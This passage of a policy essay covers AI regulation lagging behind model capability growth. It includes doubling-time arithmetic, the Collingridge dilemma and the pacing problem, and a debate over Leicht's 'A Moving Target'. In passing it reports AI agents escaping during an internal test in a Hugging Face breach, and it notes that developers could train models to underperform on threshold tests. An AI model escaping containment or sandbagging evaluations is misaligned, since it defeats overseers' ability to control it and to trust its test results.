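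In October 2025 a minister, asked about giving the AI Security Institute binding functions, said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could demand access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). AI minister Kanishka Narayan has since defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out a law. Companies may share less with testers who can punish them, so there is a case for keeping the AI Security Institute separate from any such regulator.

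An authority with staff and powers still needs time to investigate, and some of that time goes to treating companies fairly. The European Commission, which must hear a company's side before fining it, had announced no finding almost four months after its powers began. The US Commerce Department did not have to take that step and acted against Anthropic in three days.

### How far models move in the meantime

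The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Commission's powers over frontier developers began 24 months later. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

G = 2^(t/d)

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles about 3.4 times in 24 months and grows about 11-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles six times in the same period and grows 64-fold. If a hypothetical model could complete half-hour tasks at the start, its successors after 24 months could complete tasks of about five and a half hours in the first case and 32 hours in the second.

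The same formula gives the growth over other legal intervals:

| Interval | Length | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, signature to application | 94 days | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| SAFE AI Act, passage to most duties | 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| AI Act, entry into force to enforcement | 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| First AI Act standard, request to legal effect | 41 months | 58-fold | About 1,200-fold |

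METR's current doubling-time estimate of 129 days is close to the four-month case and implies about 50-fold growth over the AI Act's 24 months. The last row is not a forecast, because a small error in the doubling time leads to a large error in projected growth over 41 months, and the trend may not continue that long.

A written submission to the UK Parliament similarly objected that ministers could wait up to five years between reports on infrastructure security, although the AI Security Institute had found that relevant capabilities were doubling about every eight months. At that rate, capabilities would grow roughly 180-fold in five years.

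These calculations show that officials who write a test, a list of risks or a staffing plan at the start of a long interval will be dealing with very different models by the end. Nobody can plan precisely for the change, because the 7-month and 4-month figures are both plausible readings of recent history, and projections based on them differ about sixfold after two years.

Time horizon measures the length of tasks, and danger does not rise in proportion to it, so an 11-fold or 64-fold increase in time horizon does not mean that danger grew by the same factor. A longer time horizon may make little difference for years and then a great deal within months, when models become able to finish a particular harmful task. For example, the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model limited to half-hour tasks would probably fail at it, and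 one that manages 32-hour tasks has a fair chance. The link is weaker still in biology, because a novice's main obstacle in 2025 seems to have been laboratory skill. Defenders also get better models, and can use them to fix software flaws before attackers find them.

A law isn't necessarily out of date because models' time horizons have grown. A duty to assess and reduce serious risks applies to a model with a 32-hour time horizon as well as to one with a half-hour horizon, but a fixed list of tests would become outdated much faster.

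### Two old problems

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it fairly easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", because factories, jobs and habits depend on it. One of his examples was lead in petrol. Bengio's 2025 safety report described a closely related "evidence dilemma", but put more weight on the danger of a sudden jump in ability.

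Larry Downes described the pacing problem in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), writing that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant distinguished two causes. Many laws assume that technology will stay much as it is, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adapt. GAO's data on OSHA give some support to the second cause. Standards that OSHA finished in the 1980s took 70 months on average, and those it finished in the 1990s took 118, though the average fell to 91 in the 2000s.

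The two problems need different remedies. A government could solve the pacing problem by passing laws faster, but this would not help with Collingridge's dilemma, because legislators can act quickly and still know too little about the harm. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in under seven months, and the bill's opponents mainly complained that too little was known. Better evidence is of limited use if a government needs four years to write a rule.

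Participants at discussions summarized in 2025 by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, said that research on making AI safe was progressing more slowly than AI itself. This also limits standards, because a committee can write down good practice only if it exists. Changing the committee's voting rules will not produce a reliable test for deception, for example.

Because people will often be wrong about a new technology, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions that let them discover mistakes early and correct them easily. For AI law, this suggests asking how quickly officials could find out that an early rule was aimed at the wrong thing, and who could then change it.

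### Is it a mistake to regulate a moving target?

Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *A Moving Target* that governments do not yet know enough to regulate advanced AI comprehensively. He published the essay in July 2025, just after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. In his view, legislators keep writing rules for the AI of the day, and developers then move on. His main example is the AI Act. Legislators added a training compute threshold and duties before release to cover general-purpose models. Soon afterward, developers began to get much of their progress from letting models reason for longer during use and from continually releasing improved versions.

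Leicht doubts that governments can see such changes coming. Computing clusters are visible, but their owners can run almost any method on them. Harm and economic disruption are better evidence, but they may appear only after a sudden jump in ability, when it is too late to start building rules and institutions.

Leicht also considers rules that take effect only when models reach a defined level. He thinks the trigger will be either too vague, such as a panel's judgment, or specific enough for developers to manipulate, for instance by training a model to do badly on the test. The secret cyber benchmark in Trump's June 2026 order is harder to manipulate, but developers cannot work out whether the order covers them. Leicht adds that politicians get little credit for a law that does nothing when it passes.

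His history of the AI Act is accurate. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 also supports him, because the EU and California had focused mainly on released models, and the agents escaped during an internal test. He seems less convincing on SB 1047. He thought the leading models of 2025 would have been hard to classify under its compute threshold, but Grok-3 was well above the threshold, and the bill would have let a state agency revise it.

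The main reply to Leicht is that governments can build much of what they need before they know which technique will matter. A laboratory that can test models, an office that receives incident reports and a legal power to ask questions are useful under almost any technique. Nobody designed the AI Office's powers with escaped agents in mind, but three weeks after those powers began, the office was asking developers whether their test environments were secure. The UK institute had been testing models for about two years before Mythos Preview arrived, but if the government had waited for proof of danger before hiring anyone, it would have spent much of 2026 recruiting staff.

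Leicht agrees with much of this. He opposed the moratorium and supports transparency rules, outside evaluation and more technical skill in government. He objects that such measures are too small for the problem, and that politicians will not rally behind a warning of enormous danger followed by a request for paperwork. Later events count against the second objection. California, New York and Illinois all passed disclosure laws within about a year of his essay, and California's bill probably passed because it required so little. The first objection is stronger, because the UK institute could test Fable 5 but could not have delayed its release.

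California's experience also shows that a reporting channel is not enough if its rules are hard to change. The Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face breach fell outside SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Only the legislature can widen that definition, whereas the European Commission can amend its own compute threshold.

Agencies may also fail to use their power to update rules. When Congress created OSHA, it told the agency to adopt existing industry standards within two years and let it skip public comment. This quickly produced a large set of workplace rules, much as SB 53 turned companies' voluntary safety policies into legal duties. But the law did not require OSHA to keep those standards up to date, and GAO reported in 2012 that most had not changed in four decades, despite large advances in machinery. The EPA, by contrast, must review its limits for certain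 air pollutants at regular intervals, and its officials told GAO that this made setting standards easier. Passing an AI rule early is therefore safer if the statute names someone who can change it and sets a date by which they must consider doing so.

Building an institute early has drawbacks, since it needs funding every year and may prepare for the wrong danger. These drawbacks are small compared with those of having an unprepared government, and officials can redirect skilled testers more easily than they can recruit them in an emergency. Deciding in advance whether to let a regulator block a release is harder. A legislature that waits for clear evidence may grant the power too late, while one that acts early has to trust future officials with it. Illinois, California and New York have so far avoided that choice, and Congress would make it by passing the federal bills of late 2026.
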